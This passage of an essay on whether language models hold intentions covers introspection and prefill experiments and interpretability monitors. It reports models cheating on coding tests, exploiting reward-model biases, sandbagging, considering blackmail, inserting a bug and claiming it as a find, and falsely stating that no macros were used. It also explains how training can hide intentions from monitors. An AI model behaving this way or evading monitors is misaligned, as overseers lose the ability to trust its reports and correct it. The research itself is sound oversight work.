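However, the description is still in the prefix after the wrong article, so a model that kept no trace of its earlier choice could reread it and choose "accountant" again. To show that the original representation persists, a researcher would have to remove it at "is", force the wrong article and see whether "accountant" became less common. The scoring may also miss some persistence. "A qualified accountant" would keep the noun and repair the grammar, as one would expect if the model intended to say "accountant" and adjusted the wording to fit, but it would count as a failure because the next word is not "accountant".

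In the same test with numbers, if five dogs are present and four leave, the correct ending is "Now there is 1". Surprisingly, when the smaller models were forced to continue from "are", they almost always still gave the correct number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were much less accurate after a wrong verb, and after a wrong "is" they tended to write "1" regardless of the correct answer.

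Persistence alone is not a reliable sign of an intention, because a persistent output can come from a fresh calculation and a planned one can be easy to change. The small models' answers were more persistent, but the smallest models almost never chose "is" correctly, so the coming number was not guiding the verb. They probably worked out the subtraction when the number was due. The largest models can use the coming number to choose the verb, yet they gave a wrong answer to keep the sentence grammatical.

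G. and Lindsey interfered with a model's choice of a whole topic by using a prefill, which is text inserted at the start of a model's answer as if the model had written it. For example, they inserted "Haggis is" after a request to describe haggis and after the open request to think of a food. In all eight domains, the post-trained model was more uncertain about the rest of its answer after the open request, as if the prefill had displaced another topic. The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because the prefill narrowed an answer that could have been about anything.

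To show persistence, the model would have to steer the answer back to its own choice of food after the disturbance. Becoming uncertain is not enough, and a failed forecast could also explain the uncertainty, since a model that gave "Haggis" a low probability may be less certain about what follows.

Evidence that models can find another way to reach the same goal comes mainly from games. In Sokoban, for example, an agent's internal path switched to a longer route when the obvious one proved impossible. In text, models sometimes choose words that suit a later word, but that is different from finding a second route after the first is blocked. To test for this, a researcher could force the carrot couplet to continue with "His hunger was a", which rules out the comparison beginning "like a", and count how often the line still ends in "rabbit".

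### The model's own words and other people's

If a representation is an intention, its effects should depend on which model is writing. G. and Lindsey took answers that five post-trained models had written to the same 20 prompts and ran every model on all of them. Each model's next-token predictions had lower entropy (less uncertainty) on its own answers than on any other model's. Because each model served as both writer and reader, this result can't be explained just by one model writing more predictable text. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B did not have lower entropy on its post-trained version's answers than on other models' answers. The reduction in entropy on a model's own answers was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion (one nat is 1.44 bits).

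A model could show this effect without recognising itself as the author. Its own text contains few words that it finds unlikely, and a run of successful forecasts might make it more confident. To test this, G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed context and measured how the entropy changed from H to H′. With S = −log p for the token's surprise, the data roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β

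The slope a was similar for a post-trained model starting an answer, the same model reading web text and a base model reading web text. The constant β was strongly negative only in the first case. For example, if a were 0.5 and β were −0.3, a token twice as surprising as expected would raise the entropy by 20 per cent, and one exactly as surprising as expected would lower it by 30 per cent.

Surprise therefore has much the same effect whoever is writing, as one would expect if the model is forecasting. The extra confidence at the start of an answer could be specific to the model's own turn, but β may partly reflect position, because all the chat measurements came from the very beginning of an answer, where one word often determines how the sentence will continue.

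*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025) tested whether a model's judgement of its own words depends on its earlier internal states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

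Lindsey then repeated the test while adding a direction for "bread" to the hidden states over the original sentence, before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 disavowed the word less often, and when it accepted the word as intentional, it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding a direction for an unrelated word did not cause this drop in disavowals. Adding the "bread" direction after the inserted word, while the model read the question, had no similar effect either.

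The model's judgement must therefore draw on states computed before the inserted word, because a model that used only the text to work out again what it would have said would not have changed its answer. It is less clear what those states represent. Lindsey took the "bread" direction from states just before a model answered "Tell me about bread", so it may represent being about to speak about bread. It may equally represent bread as a topic, and a model that only checked whether the word suited its earlier states would also accept the word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* proposes a mechanism that estimates how likely the output was given those states. The paper calls the stored predictions "intentions" only in the thin sense that they are predictions of the Assistant's words, which the sampler turns into text.

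Several groups now study this ability. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues call it prefill awareness in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. G. and Lindsey examined it without adding a concept direction. They instructed Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. After the model finished answering, they replaced the attention keys and values at the user's tokens with those from a related prompt.

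When the model had freely chosen a food, swapping in the keys and values from "Describe haggis" could make it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight domains, though the timing of the swap mattered in some. The reverse swap made the model less likely to report real prefills. In five domains, the probability of reporting one started between 0.56 and 0.99, then fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap had no effect when restricted to the directions that represent surprise and entropy. The model's explicit report therefore seems to use a different mechanism from its change in confidence.

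G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intent at the user's tokens and compares it with what it wrote. But "Describe haggis" names the topic, so the replaced keys and values may only record that the user asked about haggis. An answer about pizza would then look wrong even if the model had never stored an intention. A cleaner test would use keys and values from a second open request that happened to lead to haggis without mentioning it.

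A model's explanation of its own words deserves less weight than the effect of these swaps. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used large open models to repeat Lindsey's related experiments on detecting injected concepts. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably identify it, and they tended to make up common, concrete concepts. A model that reports it meant to say "bread" may therefore have detected a match with its earlier states without having access to what those states represented.

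### What post-training changes

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to compare a base model with its post-trained version. In one prompt, a user says they took a dose of Tylenol and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the post-trained model's readout contained "safe" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg. The base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

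The pattern was similar in nine prompts in which a user mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help. Both models expressed sympathy in their answers, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model's readout while the model was still processing the user's message. The base model mostly represented these words only once the Assistant's turn had begun.

These readouts concern what the Assistant will say, not the user's next word. But the training signal may explain them without any commitment to saying it. Post-training typically rewards only the Assistant's words, so it shapes the states over the user's text to be useful for the coming answer rather than to predict the user. A system that only forecast the Assistant would also benefit from working out the Assistant's reaction early.

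Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs that the model was monitoring its own behaviour. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then prefilled its answer with the option it had rejected. Right after the prefill, "BUT" appeared strongly in the post-trained model's readout. It was much weaker in the base model, and also when the prefill contained a factual error or attributed to another person a view they would not hold.

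This looks like an objection tied to the model's own preferences, but it did not affect what the model wrote. In 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the prefilled option, and in 11 per cent it ended its turn. In the one remaining case it backtracked and said that it had no preferences. But after factual errors and misattributed views, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped. The preference therefore passes the test of belonging to the model's own turn but not the test of persistence. If a forecast of disagreement had produced "BUT", we would expect the disagreement to have followed more often.

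An agent with an intention should also notice when it fails. When the researchers told both models not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept appeared in the readout anyway. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93 per cent of trials and "damn" on 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the base model. None of these words appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues have not shown that the failure itself caused these words, and the instruction to suppress a thought might be enough to produce them.

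### Whose intention is it?

G. and Lindsey describe a view, which they credit to Janus and to Shanahan and colleagues, that a language model is a simulator. It can produce any character in its training data, and the Assistant is the one that post-training selects. On this view, the model only forecasts what the Assistant would say. It may represent the Assistant's intention to warn a user just as it represents a villain's intention to lie, and neither intention would be the model's own.

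Some evidence fits this view well. Base versions of Qwen3, trained only to predict text, chose "an" correctly slightly more often than the instruction-tuned versions at most sizes. Human writers choose "an" because they are about to write "accountant", so anyone predicting their text has to anticipate the noun. Gurnee and colleagues also cite work by Sofroniew and others in which the same internal directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the Assistant. In the OLMo-3 model, training on a fixed set of example answers was enough to produce some advantage on the model's own text, so the model didn't need to learn from the consequences of its own outputs to acquire it.

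G. and Lindsey favour the view that post-training moves a model from simulation towards what they call enaction, in which it treats the Assistant's words as its own actions. The differences between base and post-trained models support this view. So does an experiment in which all five models played a pirate. Each was still less uncertain about its own pirate text than about the others', so the effect is not limited to the Assistant character. When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 other characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in its readout at the start of its turn, but not when it spoke as Claude. A simulator that treated all characters alike would be unlikely to mark the others as fictional, unless it was only predicting that the Assistant would add a disclaimer.

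Part of the dispute is over what the intention is about. A novelist can know that a villain intends to lie without intending to deceive anyone, but the novelist does intend to write the villain's line. Likewise, a representation that controls a model's next sentence can be an intention to produce that sentence without being an intention to bring about what it describes. The distinction matters less when the output is a command that a computer will execute, because the model then acts by writing the command. Sion adds that some goal-directed responses do not require representing future outcomes, and that representing them is not enough for the goals, beliefs and desires that people often associate with intentional agency.

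The carrot couplet could help decide between the two views. A researcher could have the model write the second line in one condition and read it word by word from a user in the other. If the "rabbit" features appeared equally strongly at the line break and had the same effect on the model's predictions in both conditions, they would look like a forecast about whoever was writing. The simulator view would also gain support if adding a "bread" direction made a model write that a fictional character had meant to say "bread". The case for intention would be stronger if a representation controlled the ending only in the model's own turn and persisted after the researcher forced a different word into the line, when the model could not recompute the representation from the prompt. The representation would also have to lead the model to find another way to end on "rabbit".

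## What these methods can tell an overseer

Suppose a monitor reads the word "trick" from a model's hidden state while the model is answering a user. The state may represent the user's earlier question about card tricks, or the next scene in a story the model is writing about a swindler. Or the model may be about to deceive the user. Only the last would be a warning about the model's conduct, and it is probably much rarer than the other two.

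This rarity limits how much an alarm can mean. In an invented set of a million transcripts, the model intends to trick someone in 100, and another 20,000 merely mention tricks. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of the intentions and fires on 5 per cent of the mentions raises 95 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones:

95 / (95 + 1,000) = 9%

If the monitor fires on only 0.5 per cent of the mentions, the false alarms fall to 100:

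95 / (95 + 100) = 49%

It matters far more that a monitor can tell an intention from a mention than that it catches every intention. Suppose there are 100 intentions and 20,000 mentions. A monitor that caught every intention but also fired on 5 per cent of the mentions would raise 1,100 alarms, and only 100 would be right. A monitor that simply looked for the word would do worse, because a concept that a prompt only mentions often appears in a readout of the model's states. If the monitor fired on 80 per cent of the mentions, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be right.

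These figures assume no alarms in the other 979,900 transcripts. One alarm per thousand of these would add 980 false alarms and reduce the better monitor's 49 per cent to 8 per cent. Even that rate is hard to achieve if the monitor reads many positions. With 50 positions per transcript and an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each, about 5 per cent of harmless transcripts would trigger an alarm.

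An overseer can also apply a slower test to the flagged transcripts, such as removing the "trick" direction and checking whether the model acts differently. Suppose this test confirms 95 per cent of real intentions and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of mentions. It would reduce the first monitor's 1,095 alarms to about 90 correct ones and 100 false ones, so about 47 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct.

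### Models with known flaws

The clearest evidence that readouts can detect a bad disposition comes from models trained to misbehave. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests two such models with the Jacobian lens.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained the first model in three stages. They fine-tuned it on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, during which it learned to cheat and began to misbehave more broadly. Finally, they gave it safety training, which removed only part of the misbehaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to the version of the model from each stage and to a baseline without this training. They counted words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" among the lens's top ten at the start of each answer.

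One request was for a function to check credit card numbers. When the researchers made the answer begin with "I", the baseline's readout at that word contained "code", "request" and "prompt". The readouts of the other three versions contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". Across the 40 requests, such words were common in all three versions and almost absent from the baseline.

The words may describe the kind of assistant the model has learned to be, rather than a plan for the answer. They were not a memory of the request, which had nothing to do with deceit. They were already common after the model had trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. Half of the requests didn't mention a test that the model could have cheated on, and its visible behaviour on these requests gave no sign of misalignment. The signal was strongest at "I", which Gurnee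 and colleagues suggest may mean that the disposition is tied to the model's identity. If the words do describe the model's general disposition, they would be much more useful for deciding whether to release the model than for deciding whether to block a particular answer.

The second model, from Marks and colleagues, had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models (the programs that score answers during training), for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words on all kinds of prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a baseline model. Neither word appeared with the logit lens. A multiplication offers no obvious bias to exploit, so these words also look like a standing description of the model rather than a plan for the next answer.

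The baselines make this good evidence that the lens can detect trained-in flaws. But two flawed models are too few to estimate how often the lens would wrongly flag a sound one, and the researchers knew which words to look for.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoder, which describes hidden states in sentences, by having an AI agent investigate a version of the bias-exploiting model. The agent had to find out what was wrong with the model without being told what to look for. The model's training data included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models. The agent succeeded if its report showed that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with the autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded in 12 per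 cent of runs, while agents that could only talk to the model or use a sparse autoencoder almost never did.

The autoencoder therefore helped, but in 88 per cent of runs the agents still missed a flaw that was certainly there. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from an autoencoder for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The verbaliser, which writes the explanations, also began as a copy of the flawed model, so its mentions of the Oxford study may have come from what it had already learned from the documents rather than from the hidden state. The information would be useful to an auditor either way, but if it came from the verbaliser's earlier training, it would be weaker evidence about what the model was representing at that moment.

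These tests all come from Anthropic, which makes both the models and the tools. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its own auditing game, which evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. This extends such testing beyond Anthropic, though the game looked for hidden abilities rather than future actions. In the outside test of the Jacobian lens with known labels, the lens had only a slight advantage over the transcript's text.

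### What auditors found in working models

Auditors of a model intended for release don't know in advance whether it has a hidden aim, so they have to judge each reading by its timing, what the model does next and the results of other methods.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens readout contained "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs across six versions of the test. Runs from the same prompt share this readout, so these words can appear when the model does not attempt blackmail. They may represent the danger in the situation or an option the model considers, much as a rat's place cells can represent an arm of a maze that it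 does not enter. An overseer who treated "leverage" as a sign that the model would attempt blackmail would have raised a false alarm.

The readout also contained "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model recognised the test as artificial. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model said it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. This is good evidence that recognising the test contributed to the model's restraint. Someone who took "fake" as a sign that the model itself was being dishonest would have been wrong, because the representation helped to prevent bad behaviour.

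"Fake" can also describe someone else's deception. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the word appeared along with "fraud" and "injection" while the model read search results that the auditor had invented. The model had identified the results as an attempt to manipulate it.

Some readings from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release look more like warnings. In one transcript, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. But "fake" stayed in the readout while the model wavered between inserting the bug and making another honest attempt, so it showed that the model was considering the deception more reliably than it showed a final decision.

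In another transcript, a tool returned a wrong value, and the model replaced it with the right one without telling the user. The word "hiding" appeared in the readout before the tool returned the value, so it could not have been a reaction to the error. The word looks suspicious but probably came from earlier text. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

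Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a similar incident with their autoencoder. The correct answer to a sum was 491, but a rigged tool returned 492, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not earlier. The researchers therefore interpret these mentions as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. A separate method that traces how features influence an output supported part of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

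The autoencoder's most convincing result came from early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in other languages. The explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of another language. The researchers suspected that the behaviour came from training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such data. No comparable record exists for checking a claim that a model intends to deceive.

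In an audit, another model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told to complete a programming task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model itself never wrote this. Anyone who compared the script with the instructions could have seen the false statement, so the explanations mainly added a possible motive.

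### A measurement without a correct answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the autoencoder to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, and a grader flagged the transcript if any of the autoencoder's explanations of them referred to a test. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a rate below 1 per cent for real conversations that users had agreed to share.

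The researchers cannot observe what the model believes, so they tested whether the measured rate changed in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though some of the differences were within noise. These results support comparisons between conditions, but not a statement such as "the model believed it was in a test 20 per cent of the time".

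Among 50 real programming transcripts, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. As in the "trick" example, it confused a mention of tests with a suspicion. With only 50 transcripts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. An overseer would need about 600 harmless transcripts with no alarms to show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.5 per cent.

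### How far ahead the states look

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model's states contained its conclusion before the reasoning began, a monitor could flag a problem at that point. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on states during the reasoning to predict later tokens, the length of the reasoning and the final answer. They used 12 kinds of task and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on the same tasks.

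One task was to decide whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The prompt contains the list, so it determines the answer from the start. Yet after the smaller model had checked all but the last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.51, where chance is 0.5, and this rose to 0.97 after the last digit. Qwen3-32B gave a similar result. These models apparently worked the answer out step by step and did not hold it in a form the probe could read until they had nearly finished.

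The results for single tokens also suggest a short horizon. In the smaller model, the correct token was among the probe's top five more than half the time only for the next two tokens. The probe predicted tokens further ahead in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. The eventual length of the reasoning was hard to predict in most tasks. It was predictable in the digit task, but there it grows with the length of the list in the input, so the probe may have relied on the list's length and not on a planned length. The same objection applies to earlier probes that predicted the length of an answer from its prompt.

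On questions of general knowledge, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this a coarse gist rather than a plan, partly because the probes were less accurate than the model was when it answered without reasoning. That comparison is not decisive, because a probe reads one state at one layer, while the model can use all its states and layers. The early signal was still useful. When the probe was confident, the researchers skipped the written reasoning, which they did for 16 per cent of the questions in one common-sense test and none in the digit task. Accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. So for some easy questions, the model did not find its answer through the written reasoning.

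Newer models can do much more without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models with people on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and this time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six. The two studies used different problems and people, so their times are not directly comparable.

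The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some architecture changes also increase this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of the link with text prediction. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that, in AISI's pre-release tests of new models, many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

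This gives overseers more reason to read hidden states, but it also makes the older measurements less reassuring. The short horizon that Xu and colleagues found in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters may not hold for a model that can do, without writing anything down, work that would take a student 40 minutes. Even for the smaller models, the finding is about answers that take several steps to compute. A model can represent the aim of passing a test long before it has computed how to pass, just as a person can set out to win a chess game without knowing the final position.

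### What a reading permits

| Observation | Reasonable conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| "Trick" appears while the model reads a message | The concept is active | Who is tricking whom, and whether anyone is |
| It appears at the start of answers to unrelated prompts, but not in a baseline model | Training has given the model an unusual disposition or self-description | Whether this answer will deceive |
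| Removing it stops a deceptive act | It contributed to that act | Whether the model has a lasting aim |
| It doesn't appear | This readout found nothing at these positions | Other layers, positions, formats and later moments |

An alarm justifies a closer look. The representation is more likely to be an intention if it also controls the output and persists after a disturbance. Even then, an overseer would not know why the model would deceive. The same "trick" direction could be active when the model is planning a harmless surprise, trying to please a grader, or pursuing a long-term aim that conflicts with the user's.

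The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. In the invented million transcripts, the first monitor misses five of the 100 intentions, so a transcript without an alarm has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of containing an intention, compared with 1 in 10,000 before monitoring. If the monitor caught only half of the intentions, the chance would fall only to 1 in 20,000. Researchers could also measure the 95 per cent detection rate only on intentions they already knew about. Another model might represent its intentions in a form the monitor can't detect, and the monitor could then miss all 100.

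There are reasons to expect such gaps. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model may carry out well-practised misbehaviour automatically, without the kind of representation the Jacobian lens detects. Their cheating model gave no signal on prompts unrelated to coding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to state the trigger for a hidden behaviour, even when other methods can find it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

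Overseers can also miss an intention if they check only some tokens. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to explain one state, so its developers consider it impractical to apply it to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. If an intention were readable at only 20 of the 5,000 tokens in an answer, a check of 50 random tokens would find it about 18 per cent of the time. Sparse sampling may be part of the reason that, in the blackmail test, the autoencoder's explanations included suspicion of a test less often than the model's output did. It can't be the whole reason, because the explanations missed the suspicion even at tokens next to explicit statements of it.

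### From a rhyme to a long-range scheme

The best evidence that language models represent a word they are going to write comes from rhyming couplets, where the word is about eight tokens away. The first line makes a rhyme very likely and leaves only a few suitable words. A scheme to deceive an overseer might extend over thousands of tokens and involve tool results that the model can't predict. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives hidden scheming as a reason to study unwritten planning, but the open models in that study seldom planned far ahead, even in a couplet. Planning a rhyme one line ahead is therefore weak evidence that a model can maintain a secret strategy over thousands of tokens.

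A model that improvises its rhymes may still be capable of a long deception. At each step, it could reassess its situation, work out what serves its aim and choose the next move, without representing the whole course of events in advance. It could also write down part of the plan, in its reasoning or in a file. A monitor looking for a distant outcome in a single hidden state would find nothing in such a model, even though its actions would form a consistent pattern.

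### When training changes the readout

Once a readout can detect bad intentions, developers may be tempted to train the model until the warnings stop. Suppose a monitor measures how far a hidden state h points in direction v, and training penalises high values. Let w be a second direction, perpendicular to v, and suppose that the model deceives the user whenever the total along both directions is above 5:

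before: h = 6v, monitor reads 6, total 6

after: h = 6w, monitor reads 0, total 6

Suppose training penalizes a model whenever a monitor detects a representation of an intention to deceive the user. Training could remove the intention, or it could move the representation to where the monitor doesn't detect it, leaving the model still deceiving the user. The monitor would read 0 in both cases, so an overseer couldn't tell them apart from that reading alone. If the deception earns a reward, moving the representation lowers the penalty without giving up that reward.

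There is some evidence of this problem in written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor this reasoning, which may be fragile. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar describe a model whose reasoning had become less informative after training against a monitor. They made the reasoning more informative with a different objective, which uses no monitor and rewards reasoning that carries information about the model's output. Their method applies to text, and a penalty on hidden states may have different effects, but such a penalty would give the model a similar way to avoid the warning without changing its behaviour.

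Developers can make a readout less reliable even if they never include it in the training objective. Suppose they keep retraining and rechecking a flawed model until the readout no longer flags it. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of removing the flaw, and the readout misses 5 per cent of flawed models, the first version to pass has a 49 per cent chance of still being flawed.

Training that changes a readout can also improve behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues took partial transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work, added questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained the model only on its answers. Afterwards it behaved better in similar situations without being asked these questions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its readout. Removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement, so they were contributing to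 the behaviour. An overseer would have to repeat this kind of check after any such training, because the readout's earlier track record comes from a model with different weights.
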